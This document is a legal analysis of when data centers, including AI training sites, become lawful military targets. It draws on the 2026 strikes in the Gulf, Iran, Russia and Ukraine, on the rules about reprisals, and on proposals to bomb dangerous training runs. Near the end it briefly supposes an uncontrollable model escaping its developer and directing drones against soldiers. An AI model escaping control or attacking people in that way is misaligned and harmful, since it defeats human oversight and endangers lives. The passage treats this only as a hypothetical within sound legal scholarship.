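Current law does not exempt data centers from attack just because civilians depend on them. Armies may attack a bridge or power station that civilians badly need if it contributes effectively to military action, attacking it offers a definite military advantage, and the expected civilian harm is not excessive. States have given extra protection to a short list of objects, including hospitals, drinking water installations, dams and nuclear power stations, but data centers are not on it. Moffet and Travers themselves accept that a center may be a military objective if it processes data for military operations. SMEX also assumes that data centers can become lawful targets, since it asks governments and companies to separate military from civilian computing to prevent this.

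The argument is stronger as a case for a new rule, since few other buildings support so many unrelated civilian services. But a complete ban would let an army safely run its targeting software from a commercial data center, so its enemy would have little reason to obey the ban. The ICRC is developing a more modest measure, a digital emblem that would mark the servers of hospitals and aid organizations as a red cross marks an ambulance. Hickey and colleagues caution that the emblem may not solve the problem of shared infrastructure.

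### A campus of four buildings

Suppose two neighboring countries are at war, and the defender's largest cloud company has a campus of four data center buildings near the border. Covered walkways connect the buildings, and all four draw power from one substation. The defender's army rents a hall in Building 2 to run software that chooses artillery targets.

| Object | What it does | Is it a military objective? |
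|---|---|---|
| Building 1 | Hosts banks and online shops | No |
| Building 2 | Runs the army's targeting software in one hall, and a hospital group's records in the others | Yes, all of it, on the majority view. On Schmitt's view, only the army's hall if the attacker can find it and hit it alone |
| Building 3 | Stores staff files for the national parks | No |
| Building 4 | Trains an AI model that the company will sell abroad | No on the majority view. On the American view, only if the income sustains the war |
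| Substation | Powers all four buildings | Probably, because it powers the targeting software, unless backup generators would leave the attacker with no definite advantage |

The attacker may not destroy the whole campus in one raid just because the army is a customer there. Even when attacking Building 2, it must take precautions and weigh the harm to civilians, including patients whose doctors need the records.

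If an attacker's spies report only that the enemy army uses a four-building data center campus, without saying which building, the attacker may not attack any of the four. It has to keep looking, and if it never learns more, it must presume that each building is civilian.

Suppose instead that the attacker identifies Building 2 correctly, but the army moves its software to another city the night before the raid. The building is then civilian again, unless the attacker has good evidence that the army will come back. A commander who bombs it has not necessarily broken the law, because the law judges commanders by the information reasonably available to them. It would be much harder to defend a commander who relied on a month-old report without checking it.

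The company could also change the result by accident if, to use its machines efficiently, it let its scheduling software spread the army's work across all four buildings. Each building would then contribute to military action, and the banks and the parks service could lose their buildings' protection without knowing it. Destroying any one building would achieve less, because the other three could take over its work, and Alcala and Nasu might find no definite advantage in hitting just one. The army could avoid putting the other tenants at risk by paying for machines in a separate building, kept out of the shared pool.

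## The 2026 attacks on data centers in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia

In 2026 armies attacked commercial data centers in two wars. Iran struck Amazon's sites in the Gulf, American and Israeli forces reportedly hit at least two data centers in Tehran, and in the autumn Russia and Ukraine began hitting each other's data centers. The law of armed conflict clearly applied, because both wars were already under way. It is still unresolved whether the buildings were serving an army and, if they were not, whether one side may hit a civilian building because the other side did so first.

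### Iran's strikes in the Gulf

After the American and Israeli attack of February 28, Iran launched hundreds of drones and missiles at neighboring states. On March 1 it flew Shahed 136 drones into two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Klonowska and Schmitt write in Just Security that the drones started fires and cut the power, and that firefighting caused further damage. Amazon reported "structural damage" and disrupted power delivery, according to The Intercept (2026). People in the Emirates could not use banking and food-delivery apps. Amazon urged its customers to back up their data in other regions. Its Emirati sites were still not working normally on March 11.

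A third Amazon data center, in Bahrain, also suffered damage, apparently because a drone hit something nearby. UNIDIR counts all three sites as targets, but Klonowska and Schmitt leave open whether the drone narrowly missed the data center or was attacking something else. If Iran was aiming at the data center, it needed to show that the building was a military objective. If it was aiming at a legitimate target nearby, the damage to the data center was incidental harm, which Iran only had to keep from being excessive.

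On March 31 Iranian state media widened the threats, announcing that Iran would target American companies including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta, Oracle, Intel, Palantir and Nvidia, according to an article from Georgia Tech. The next day another drone hit an Amazon data center in Bahrain, the Financial Times reported. On April 2 Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data center in Dubai. Although the announcement named companies, Iran would still have had to assess each building before attacking it.

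Iran also had to satisfy the law on the use of force. It had a strong claim to self-defense against the United States and Israel, since most scholars considered their attack unlawful. Its claim against the Emirates and Bahrain was weaker. Both host American forces, and the General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression covers a state that lets another use its territory to attack a third. Iran would have to prove that each had allowed this. Even then, it could use only the force necessary to stop the attacks, and burning a commercial cloud site probably would not help stop them unless the American campaign depended on the site.

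Klonowska and Schmitt leave that body of law aside but note that Iran's bombardment itself created an armed conflict between Iran and each of the two Gulf states, so Iran could not avoid the targeting rules by arguing that its real enemies were elsewhere.

### Why lawyers judged the Gulf strikes differently

Sources report Iran's reason for the strikes in two ways. Iranian state television said, in the translation that Klonowska and Schmitt quote, that the Revolutionary Guards struck "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. According to Moffet and Travers, Iran claimed that the data centers were legitimate targets because they supported such activities. The first reason is no defense, because an attacker has to establish what a building does before bombing it. The second could make the data centers lawful targets, but it needs evidence.

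There is no public evidence that American forces used these particular buildings, and Amazon's Pentagon contract does not establish that they did. Klonowska and Schmitt note that the United States would have needed special authorization to store its data in a commercial site in the Gulf. Its forces presumably relied on Amazon data centers to run Claude during the war, but those could be anywhere. Armies do prefer to have computing power close to the fighting, because data takes time to travel. If American forces used the Gulf sites at all, they more likely ran AI models there than stored files.

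Iran's best argument is the need for nearby computing. According to ICT4Peace, AI-assisted systems reportedly helped American forces identify, locate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in 24 hours. An enemy would gain a great deal by slowing such a system down. But this shows only that some data center was valuable, not that any particular one was. Klonowska and Schmitt cite a manual on air warfare that requires a contribution to military action to be "actual and discernible, not merely hypothetical or speculative".

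They conclude that the strikes were unlawful if the buildings neither served an army nor were almost certain to do so later. If the buildings did serve an army, the legality of the strikes would also depend on the civilian harm and military advantage Iran expected, and neither is public. They therefore reach no final judgment.

Moffet and Travers go further and call the Iranian attacks "likely war crimes", though they start from almost the same facts, including the lack of public information to support Iran's claim. They disagree with Klonowska and Schmitt partly because they think an attack on a shared data center may be indiscriminate even if an army uses it. In their view, proof of American military use would therefore not clear Iran. Klonowska and Schmitt think such proof would make the building a military objective, and the next question would be whether the attack was proportionate.

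The other difference concerns what one may infer from Iran's silence, since Iran may have had intelligence that it did not publish. That matters especially for war crimes, which require a guilty mind. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) makes it a crime to *intentionally* direct attacks against civilian objects. A commander who honestly but carelessly believed that American targeting software ran in the building might not be guilty of that crime, though Iran as a state would still have broken the rule that doubtful objects count as civilian. On the public record, "probably unlawful" is therefore easier to defend than "likely war crimes".

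### The strikes on Tehran

On March 5, American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran, according to Moffet and Travers, who describe the raid as a response to the attack on Amazon. On March 11, a missile hit a data center of the state-run Bank Sepah. Georgia Tech, citing The Jerusalem Post, tentatively attributes the strike to American or Israeli forces.

Moffet and Travers say there is too little information to judge whether the March 5 raid was a war crime, although they think such strikes risk being indiscriminate. They judged Iran more strictly. They might answer that Iran gave a reason lawyers could test, while nobody even knew which of Tehran's fifteen data centers had been damaged. But neither side may attack a building on a guess, so missing evidence of military use should count the same way for both.

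Bank Sepah is the more interesting target because it has real links to the armed forces. The United States sanctioned it in 2007 for financing Iran's missile program, and several banks tied to the armed forces later merged into it. On the majority view, such financial ties do not make a bank's data center a military objective. The attacker has a stronger case under the American "war-sustaining" reading, because it could argue that wrecking the bank's computers would interrupt military pay and purchasing. It would still have to show a definite military advantage, which would be very small if the bank could restore its accounts from a copy within days.

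### The exchange between Russia and Ukraine

Between late September and October 8, Russian forces damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026). The Russian Defense Ministry used the phrase "forced digital detox" to describe the campaign.

Ukraine replied by attacking Yandex, often called Russia's Google. On the night of October 7, its drones hit the company's data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow. The site caught fire and stopped working, but nobody was hurt. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, writes that it reportedly houses two of the three supercomputers on which Yandex trains AI models. On October 9, drones disabled part of a second data center, in the Kaluga region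 southwest of Moscow. By October 11, a third, near Vladimir, east of Moscow, was completely offline. Ukraine had hit three of the company's six large data centers in four days. *Data centre warfare* (2026), an analysis by DIESL, a research group at Aalto University and Oxford, adds that Ukrainian drones also struck a facility used by Sberbank, Russia's largest bank.

Benson's *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (2026) notes that Ukraine had been attacking infrastructure important to Russia's biggest businesses for months, but that data centers were a new target. The outages spread well beyond Yandex's own products. Meduza lists the mobile operator MegaFon, Russian Railways, T-Bank, the classified-ads site Avito and several news sites among those affected. DIESL adds taxi apps, digital wallets, airport websites and glucose monitors. It also found public and private organizations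 in Belarus, Moldova and Central Asia that use Yandex for email or for the system that directs users to websites, so people in countries that are not fighting could also have lost service. Yandex had not restored its services by October 12, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026).

According to DIESL, Russia has more to lose than Ukraine from attacks on data centers. Ukraine moved its critical government and banking systems abroad in 2022, while sanctions and Russia's own policy of digital sovereignty have concentrated critical systems in data centers inside Russia. This difference might make retaliation attractive to Ukraine, but the greater harm to Russian society does not make the data centers military objectives.

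### What each side offered as a justification

Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the UN General Assembly deplored the invasion as aggression by 141 votes to 5. Every Russian strike on Ukraine is therefore part of an unlawful use of force, whatever it hits. Ukraine is defending itself and may use force inside Russia as far as necessity and proportionality allow. The targeting rules, including the presumption that an object is civilian in case of doubt, apply equally to both countries.

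"Forced digital detox" is a joke about people losing the internet, and it doesn't mention any military use of the buildings. Some of them could still have been military targets, since an army may want computing power near the front even if its government has moved the ministries' files abroad. But Russia would have to show this for each site, and if it aimed to deprive Ukrainians of online services, as the joke implies, the attacks were unlawful.

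Russian commanders also face some legal risk. In 2024 the ICC issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian officers and officials, including the former defense minister Sergei Shoigu, over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity network. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the four were responsible for directing attacks at civilian objects. They added that even where a power installation might have been a military objective, the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive. A prosecutor could apply the same analysis to data centers. Ukrainian commanders face less risk at the ICC, because Russia is not a member and Ukraine declared on joining that for seven years it would not accept the court's jurisdiction over war crimes by its own nationals.

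Ukraine's President, Volodymyr Zelensky, told journalists that the Sasovo strike was a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers, which he said were continuing. Meduza quotes him as saying, "We hit back. I can't give you all the details." He did not describe any military use of the site.

*Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines four legal questions raised by the attacks and the justifications on both sides. In November, the pro-Russian outlet ANNA News publicized the article under a headline declaring that Ukraine's strikes violate international law. The text under the headline makes a milder claim: according to Milanovic and Schmitt, the strikes *may* conflict with the law of armed conflict because Ukraine had not presented confirmation that the sites served military purposes. This summary is a poor guide to an article about both countries,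 but the point it attributes to Milanovic and Schmitt is sound and applies to Russia's strikes as well.

### Whether the Yandex sites could have been military objectives

Ukraine had used a better argument than retaliation a few months earlier. After it struck warehouses of the online retailer Wildberries on July 18, Zelensky said that they supplied components for drones and navigation equipment. Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* points out that this would justify attacking only the warehouses that supplied such components. An air defense network may count as one target because its parts work together for a military purpose, but "what unites the Wildberries warehouses is a shareholder", and ownership is not part of the definition of a military objective.

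The same holds for Yandex. Even if Ukraine could prove that the Russian army used the company's servers at Vladimir, that would have no bearing on whether its Kaluga site was a lawful target, unless the army's software actually ran across both sites.

Ukraine could make its strongest case for the attack on Sasovo because of the data center's location. The data center is inside the Sasta machine-tool plant, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* (2026). Factories use machine tools to make gun barrels and missile parts as well as tractors. If Sasta supplied arms factories, the plant might be a military objective, and on the majority view a data center in the same building would lose its protection. If Yandex had a separate building on the grounds, that building would remain civilian, and Ukraine would have to count the damage to it as incidental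 harm. In both cases Ukraine would need evidence of what Sasta was making.

The supercomputers could also be used to argue that the strikes were lawful. Training AI models does not in itself contribute to military action. It could if the models were for the Russian army, but Ukraine has not publicly shown that they were. By October 23, Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) was presenting the campaign as damage to Russian AI in general. Such damage is closer to economic harm than to a definite military advantage.

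The civilian evidence is also inconclusive. DIESL found that only about 5 percent of Russian public-sector domains appear to depend directly on Yandex, which suggests that the state relies little on the company for its websites. But an army is unlikely to run its targeting software from a public web address, so the figure is weak evidence about military use.

### Whether retaliation can justify hitting a civilian object

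If the Yandex sites were civilian, Ukraine's remaining defense would be that Russia did the same first. The law has a name for this. A belligerent reprisal is an act that would normally violate the law of armed conflict but that a state commits in order to make its enemy stop violating that law. Reprisals were once the main way of enforcing the rules, and where they are still permitted they must meet strict conditions:

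1. The enemy has committed a serious violation.
2. The purpose is to make the enemy comply, not to punish it.
3. Other measures have failed, and the enemy has ignored a warning.
4. The reprisal is proportionate to the violation.
5. The decision comes from the highest level of government.
6. The reprisal ends as soon as the enemy complies.

An attack on a military objective does not need to be justified as a reprisal. In January 2023 Russia's Defense Ministry said it had killed 600 Ukrainian soldiers in a retaliatory missile strike, according to the Lieber Institute's *Reprisals in International Humanitarian Law*. Enemy soldiers are lawful targets anyway, so the motive made no legal difference.

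A state also cannot answer a lawful attack with a reprisal. In October 2022 an explosion damaged the Kerch Strait Bridge between Russia and Crimea, and two days later Russia fired missiles at cities across Ukraine in what President Vladimir Putin called a response. The Lieber Institute's *The Kerch Strait Bridge Attack, Retaliation, and International Law* explains that the bridge was a military objective because Russian forces had regularly used it to supply their troops. Without an earlier violation by Ukraine, Russia had no legal basis for a reprisal.

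Treaty law fairly clearly bars Russia and Ukraine from attacking civilian objects in reprisal. Article 52(1) of Additional Protocol I provides that civilian objects may not be the object of attack "or of reprisals". Schmitt drew attention to this rule in Just Security in July 2026, before the exchange over data centers began, and noted that both countries are parties to the protocol. Article 51 adds that an enemy's violations do not release a state from its duties toward civilians. Under the law of treaties, a state may normally suspend a treaty that the other side has seriously breached, but not the provisions of humanitarian treaties that protect people, particularly those that ban reprisals.

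Some states accepted the ban only with qualifications. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that if an enemy made serious and deliberate attacks on civilians or civilian objects, it would consider itself entitled to take measures the Protocol otherwise prohibits, but only as far as necessary to make the enemy stop. It would first give a formal warning, and the decision would come from the highest level of government. Italy, Germany and Egypt declared that they would react to violations with all means admissible under international law, which leaves open whether they could take reprisals against civilian objects.

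Neither Ukraine nor the Soviet Union, whose obligations Russia inherited, made a reservation about reprisals when it joined, and a state cannot add one later on its own. Ukraine could not escape the ban by leaving the Protocol either, because a withdrawal takes a year to take effect, and a state still at war then remains bound until the war ends.

Ukraine would probably not have met even Britain's conditions. Russia's strikes may well have been a serious violation, and Zelensky is the highest authority in the country. But "we hit back" sounds more like retaliation than an attempt to make Russia comply, and he cited no formal warning. Stopping the Russian strikes may have been his purpose, and politicians do not usually talk like lawyers, but the condition about purpose exists because almost any act of revenge can be described afterward as deterrence.

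**Customary law.** The ban on reprisals is less certain for states outside the Protocol, which include Iran, Israel and the United States. The 1949 Geneva Conventions forbid reprisals against people in enemy hands, such as prisoners of war and the inhabitants of occupied territory, but they do not cover a bank in an enemy city. In 2000 a trial chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal held, in the *Kupreškić* case, that customary law now forbids reprisals against civilians everywhere. Critics replied that the judges had relied more on humanitarian principle than on the conduct of states. In its 2005 study of customary law, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) saw a strong trend toward a ban but found it difficult to conclude that one had already formed for civilians during hostilities.

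The same tribunal later convicted the Croatian Serb leader Milan Martić without relying on an absolute ban on reprisals. In May 1995, after a Croatian offensive, he had ordered rockets with cluster warheads fired at Zagreb, killing seven people. His defense argued that the attack was a lawful reprisal. The trial judges rejected this argument in 2007. They found that the attack was not a last resort, because peace talks were under way, and that he had given no formal warning. Most acts of wartime retaliation would fail to qualify as lawful reprisals for similar reasons.

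Iran would also have trouble justifying the Amazon strikes as a reprisal, because a reprisal is meant to put pressure on the state that broke the law. Iran's grievance was against the United States and Israel. Although Amazon is an American company, its buildings in the Emirates are not part of the United States, and most of the people who lost access to their banking apps were in the Emirates.

The American government has long objected to the Protocol's bans on reprisals. It argues that they remove a deterrent and leave a country that follows the rules with no effective way to respond to an enemy that bombs its cities, especially if the enemy can veto action in the Security Council, as Russia can. Opponents of reprisals answer that they hurt people who had no part in the violation, and that each side usually believes the other started it. In the 1980s Iran and Iraq bombed each other's cities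 for years, and each described its raids as retaliation. That war supports the opponents' argument, although nobody can count the attacks that fear of reprisals has prevented.

**Reprisals in peacetime.** All these rules apply only in war. A state at peace may not use force as a reprisal, as the General Assembly stated in its 1970 declaration on friendly relations between states. In the exchange of sabotage that proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction envisage, if one power secretly ruined a rival's training run, the rival could not lawfully bomb a data center in retaliation. It would need a valid claim of self-defense or some other recognized ground. If the two went to war and one of them was the United States, the treaty ban on reprisals would not protect their data centers from each other.

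### The attacks compared, and their effect on the law

| Strike | Claimed basis | Public evidence of military use | Legal judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran on Amazon in the Emirates and Bahrain, March 1 | The sites' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities | None about these buildings; Amazon holds a Pentagon cloud contract | Klonowska and Schmitt: unlawful if no army used the sites, but the public facts are insufficient. Moffet and Travers: likely war crimes |
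| Iran on Amazon in Bahrain, April 1, and reportedly on Oracle in Dubai, April 2 | A threat against named American companies | None; the Oracle strike rests on Iranian state media | Ownership by an American company is not enough |
| United States and Israel on data centers in Tehran, March 5; a missile on Bank Sepah, March 11 | None in the accounts cited here | Bank Sepah's financial ties to the armed forces | Moffet and Travers: too little information on the March 5 raid. Bank Sepah is civilian on the majority view unless its computers did military work |
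| Russia on data centers of at least eight Ukrainian companies, from late September | A "forced digital detox" | None in that description | Unlawful unless Russia can show that each site served Ukraine's forces |
| Ukraine on three Yandex sites, October 8 to 11, and a facility used by Sberbank | Retaliation | The Sasovo site is inside a machine-tool plant; nothing published shows that the army used the servers | Retaliation is no defense under Additional Protocol I. Milanovic and Schmitt, as ANNA News reports them: possibly unlawful, for lack of proof |

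The many attacks in 2026 have not created a new customary rule that data centers are lawful targets, because none of these governments claimed a legal right to bomb data centers as such. Iran claimed that the Amazon sites helped its enemies' forces, which presupposes that a data center doing no military work is protected. By the reasoning in *Nicaragua*, such a defense confirms that protection.

Ukraine's explanation poses a bigger problem for the law, because Zelensky defended a strike by pointing to Russia's conduct. If many governments argued this way and others accepted it, lawyers might have to reconsider whether customary law forbids reprisals against civilian objects. But a remark to journalists is weak evidence of a change in custom, and it could not alter Ukraine's obligations to Russia under the Protocol. Friendly governments may also stay silent about the Yandex strikes out of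 sympathy for Ukraine, and their silence would be as weak a sign of their legal views as the silence after Israel's raid on Syria's reactor.

Tribunals have likewise rejected the defense that the other side did the same thing, though it can affect punishment. At Nuremberg, the judges did not base Admiral Karl Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of the law of submarine warfare, partly because the British and American navies had also waged unrestricted submarine warfare. Russia and Ukraine might each benefit from similar leniency, but that would not make the data centers they destroyed lawful targets.

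The attacks are even weaker precedents for bombing a data center in peacetime to stop a dangerous AI model. Every attacker was already at war, and none said it feared what a model might become. The Sasovo strike came closest in its effects, because it reportedly shut down a site with two of Yandex's three AI supercomputers, but Zelensky said it was a response to Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centers.

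## Data centers that train AI models but serve no armed force

People who propose stopping a training run mostly have in mind a commercial laboratory training a general-purpose model that no army uses yet. Because the laboratory's data center serves no armed force at the time of the strike, an attacker could call it a military objective only because of its purpose, meaning its intended future use.

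### Evidence of intended military use

*The Conduct of Hostilities and International Humanitarian Law* (2017), the final report of an International Law Association study group, gives the fullest guidance on an object's purpose. An attacker needs clear indications that the enemy will use the object for military action, for example because the enemy has decided to do so but has not yet started. The information must be objective enough that a reasonable commander would reach the same conclusion, and it must concern a specific object, not a class of objects. The commander does not need proof beyond reasonable doubt, but a worst-case contingency plan is not enough, because an army could find some use for almost anything.

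Klonowska and Schmitt propose a stricter standard in Just Security, under which military use must be certain or almost certain. The difference could decide a case in which an army has signed a contract that it may still cancel. The study group's standard seems more workable, because plans can always change and no commander could be literally certain of future use.

In his July 2026 article for Just Security, Schmitt gives the example of a warehouse full of off-the-shelf electronics that could go into drones. The parts and the warehouse are both civilian until the army buys the parts or someone firmly commits them to military production. But if the warehouse regularly sends such parts to the army, both the warehouse and any undelivered parts meant for the army already contribute to military action. A general-purpose model in training resembles the uncommitted electronics. An army would find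 such a model useful, as it would many commercial products.

### Customers, contracts and requisition

Armies buy general-purpose AI. According to Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Meta, Google, Palantir, Anthropic and OpenAI have partnered with the American military and its allies to develop military AI systems. An attacker could argue that armies adopt every leading model sooner or later, so whoever trains one is equipping an army. The argument has some force if an army adopted each of a company's earlier models within weeks of its release. But it concerns a whole class of objects, and is not evidence that an army is going to use a particular data center.

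A contract can be better evidence, depending on what the army has bought. Moffet and Travers give a data center under explicit contract to host future military AI as an example of purpose, whereas Klonowska and Schmitt consider the use of the building itself. They would probably all agree that a contract to train a targeting model at a particular site by a particular date shows purpose, because the army has decided to use the site's work. A contract for access to a company's finished models would not show the attacker where the company is training its next one.

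Contracts can also end suddenly. Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026) describes how the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful uses" and Anthropic resisted. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk and excluded it from defense procurement, a decision that went before the courts. OpenAI took on classified defense work under negotiated terms. But according to Klonowska and Schmitt, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth intended to keep Anthropic's Claude in military systems for up to six months. An enemy that relied on news of the split would have been wrong about which models American forces were using.

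Many governments can also commandeer private technology. The American Defense Production Act lets the president make companies put government orders first, and China's 2010 mobilization law allows the state to requisition civilian resources. The study group considered a similar power that Britain had during the Falklands War of 1982 to require merchant ships to carry troops and supplies. The group concluded that if the order was general, no ship became a military objective by purpose until the enemy could determine which ships Britain was going to take. By the same reasoning, a general power to requisition computing clusters should not make any particular cluster a target, but an order to hand over a named cluster to the army would.

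When a company trains one model for both the army and the public, the data center can qualify as a military objective if the army's commitment is firm, however many civilians will also use the model. The data center is harder to classify when the company first trains a general model for everyone and then adapts it for the army in a second, much shorter run. The site of the second run clearly serves the army. The site of the first might qualify under the broad American reading of an effective contribution, but probably not under the study group's narrower one.

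### Unfinished factories and wartime raids on research

The closest ruling on a facility not yet in use concerns Eritrea's Hirgigo power station, near the port of Massawa. Ethiopian jets bombed it on May 28, 2000, while engineers were still testing the plant. In the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission's *Partial Award*, a majority found that Hirgigo was a military objective. They reasoned that Massawa's naval base was a military objective, that the existing plant supplying the base's power contributed to military action, and that Hirgigo would replace that plant, which an Eritrean official had described as "on its last legs".

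The commission's president, Hans van Houtte, disagreed. He wrote that an object's contribution must be effective in the actual situation, or else anything potentially useful to enemy troops could become a target. He thought Ethiopia had not sufficiently specified what Hirgigo would do for Eritrea's forces. *Critiquing the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission's Interpretation of the Rules* (Andemariam, Tesfalidet and Affa, 2025) adds that Ethiopia presented no evidence on this point, while Eritrea offered evidence that its Defense Ministry used at most 4 percent of the country's non-military power supply.

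Andemariam and his co-authors also say the majority stated that a state at war need not wait until an object is in use before attacking it, but in the award that is Ethiopia's argument. The majority expressly agreed only that "purpose" means intended future use, though its result comes close to accepting Ethiopia's argument.

Even the majority's approach would do little to justify attacking a commercial AI laboratory. Hirgigo could be expected to power the naval base because it was replacing the plant that already did so, but it is harder to predict which army, if any, will use a commercial model. In addition, destroying a power station cuts off its electricity, whereas an army can keep using a model after the data center that trained it is destroyed.

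An attack on a half-built arms factory is easier to justify legally than one on a power station, because the factory's product has no civilian market. The same is true of an army's weapons laboratory. In August 1943 British bombers attacked Peenemünde, the research station where the German army was developing the V-2 rocket, more than a year before Germany first fired one at an enemy city.

The Norwegian heavy-water plant at Vemork looks more like a commercial laboratory. It belonged to a private company, Norsk Hydro, which used it mainly to make hydrogen for fertilizer. The plant also produced heavy water, which German scientists wanted for a nuclear reactor after Germany occupied Norway. Norwegian commandos blew up the heavy-water equipment in February 1943. After Germany repaired it, American bombers attacked the plant that November, killing about twenty Norwegian civilians but doing little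 damage to the equipment. In February 1944 Norwegian saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the remaining stock to Germany.

The heavy-water equipment would probably have met today's definition of a military objective, though that definition dates from 1977 and did not bind the Allied planners. Germany controlled the plant and wanted its heavy water for war research, and almost nobody else needed so much of it. Germany was in fact far from building an atomic bomb, but Allied planners could not be sure of that at the time. The case for bombing a commercial training run in peacetime would be much weaker, because the run has no known military customer and its product would have millions of civilian uses.

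Iran's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor shows the difference between the law on resorting to force and the law on conducting hostilities. On September 30, 1980, about a week after Iraq invaded Iran, Iranian jets bombed the reactor, which Israel destroyed the following June. Iran was already defending itself, so it did not need the theory of preventive self-defense on which Israel relied. But it still had to show that Iraq intended the reactor for military use.

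### The timing problem

Suppose two countries are at war, and a company in one of them uses a single data center for 100 days to train a model for that country's army. The army will start using the model a week after training ends.

Until the training run ends, the army has no finished model, so the attacker must rely on the building's purpose. Bombing it would delay the model or keep the army from getting it at all. Lawyers disagree about how distant such a benefit may be. The International Law Association group saw good reason to read "definite" military advantage as strictly as the "concrete and direct" advantage in the rule on proportionality in attack, which excludes gains that would appear only in the long term. It also reported the view that the test for choosing a target is looser. An attack to stop a model that the army expects within weeks could pass on either view, but an attack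 to stop one that might change the balance of power in three years would fail on the stricter view.

The benefit also depends on backups of the partly trained model. If the only copies are in the building, a bomb on day 90 destroys all 90 days of work. If the company copies each day's work to another city, it loses one day of work plus the time it takes to find other chips. An attacker that knew about the outside copies and a spare cluster ready to take over might gain no definite advantage.

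Klonowska and Schmitt argue that past training alone does not make a data center a military objective after the run ends. The army has its copy of the model, and bombing the building does not take it away. Similarly, the study group gives the example of a military cable whose destruction may offer no definite advantage because the network reroutes the traffic. Klonowska and Schmitt think that destroying one of several data centers that store an army's data still offers a definite but limited advantage. That is less convincing for a finished model, since each remaining copy can do everything the lost one could. The building could become a target again if the company used it to update the model for the army or to run it in combat.

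León Castellanos-Jankiewicz of the Asser Institute told The Intercept that legality depends on what a specific facility is doing "at the specific moment". This is hard to apply to a training site, because the best evidence of military use usually appears when an army tests and adopts the finished model, and by then the site may no longer matter. In practice, an attacker needs evidence during training that the army has made a firm commitment to the model, such as a contract or an order.

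### Military advantage when there is no war

If the countries are at peace, the law of armed conflict generally does not apply yet. Lubin lists a few duties that extend into peacetime, such as the duty of Additional Protocol I's parties to review the legality of new weapons, but these concern a state's own preparations, not which foreign buildings are military objectives. On the prevailing view, the first bomb begins the armed conflict and must itself comply with the targeting rules.

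When a strike on a data center would itself start the conflict, it is unclear what "military action" the data center contributes to, because the two armies are not yet fighting. A better reading is that the object must contribute to what the enemy's forces can do in the conflict that the strike begins, since otherwise even a parked bomber would be a civilian object during a surprise attack. An army's own AI laboratory might make such a contribution, but a commercial laboratory would do so only if the army were going to use its work in that conflict.

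An attacker cannot justify a strike by predicting that it would make the other government take over all the country's AI companies for the war effort, because nobody has made that decision at the time of the attack. If an attacker could rely on a reaction it expected to provoke, it could turn almost any civilian industry into a target by attacking it.

The definition of "military advantage" is a greater obstacle to justifying an attack. The study group, following the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol, writes that military advantage generally consists of gaining ground or weakening the enemy's armed forces. Political gains do not count. Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction mainly want to prevent one state from dominating the others. In IAPS's summary, they hope that the United States and China will advance slowly together, each under the threat of sabotage by the other. That is a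 political goal, even if it is a good one. The Claims Commission's view that pressure to end a war is a military advantage would not apply in peacetime.

A government could answer that superintelligence would let its rival disarm it, so stopping the training run protects its own forces. This argument does concern armed forces, but the advantage is more hypothetical than definite, because it depends on whether the run succeeds, whether the rival's army then gets the model and whether the model works as feared. The government would also be confusing its reason for going to war with the military value of destroying a particular building. The danger of a disarming attack should be considered under self-defense instead.

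### Whether stopping an uncontrollable model is a military advantage

Advocates of a worldwide ban, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, mainly fear that nobody would be able to control a superintelligent model, whoever built it. A strike that prevented that loss of control might save everyone, including the attacker and the country it bombed, but it is hard to call that a military advantage.

A private laboratory might study deadly viruses so carelessly that a pandemic is likely. Destroying it might save millions of lives, but it would still be a civilian object if it did nothing for any army and its loss would weaken none. The study group would require an object to add to the war-fighting capabilities of a party to the conflict, and a model that has escaped its developer may not add to any party's capabilities.

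The best counterargument is that Article 52(2) refers to "military action" without specifying whose. If an escaped system were directing drones against the attacker's soldiers, the machines running it would be contributing to something very like military action, and disabling them would protect the soldiers. That argument might justify attacking a system that is already fighting, but it does not justify attacking a training run, because the model might never escape, or might escape without attacking anyone.

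The gravest reason for bombing a commercial laboratory therefore does not make it a lawful target. Security Council authorization might not change this, because lawyers generally think the law of armed conflict still applies when the Council authorizes force. The Council could instead order the host government to shut the laboratory down. Troops who took over the site and switched off the machines would not be attacking it in the legal sense, but a separate rule forbids an army to seize enemy property unless it is militarily necessary.

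This result seems perverse if the danger is real and only bombing can stop it. But if a state could treat any dangerous laboratory as a military objective, it could also justify attacking virus laboratories and chemical plants, and it would be the one judging the danger.

### Four training runs

The table covers only whether each data center is a military objective, assuming that a war is under way or that the strike begins one. A strike on any of the four would also need a lawful ground for using force.

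| Case | During the run | After the run |
|---|---|---|
| **State weapons program:** an army trains a model to direct its drones, in its own data center | Yes | Yes, if the army still uses the building |
| **Signed military contract:** a company is training a targeting model for the army at an agreed site, for delivery in two months | Yes, if the commitment is firm and delaying the model would offer a definite advantage | No, unless the site updates or runs the model for the army |
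| **Purely commercial laboratory:** a company is training a general-purpose model to sell to the public | No | No, unless an army starts using the site |
| **Secret run that breaks a treaty:** a hidden data center is training a model larger than the treaty allows, and nobody knows for whom | No, unless there is reliable evidence of intended military use | No, unless an army is using the site |

The state weapons program most resembles Peenemünde. The attacker does not have to predict who will use the model, because the army is building it for itself. The attacker still has to consider backups, since an army that can resume training elsewhere the next day may lose very little.

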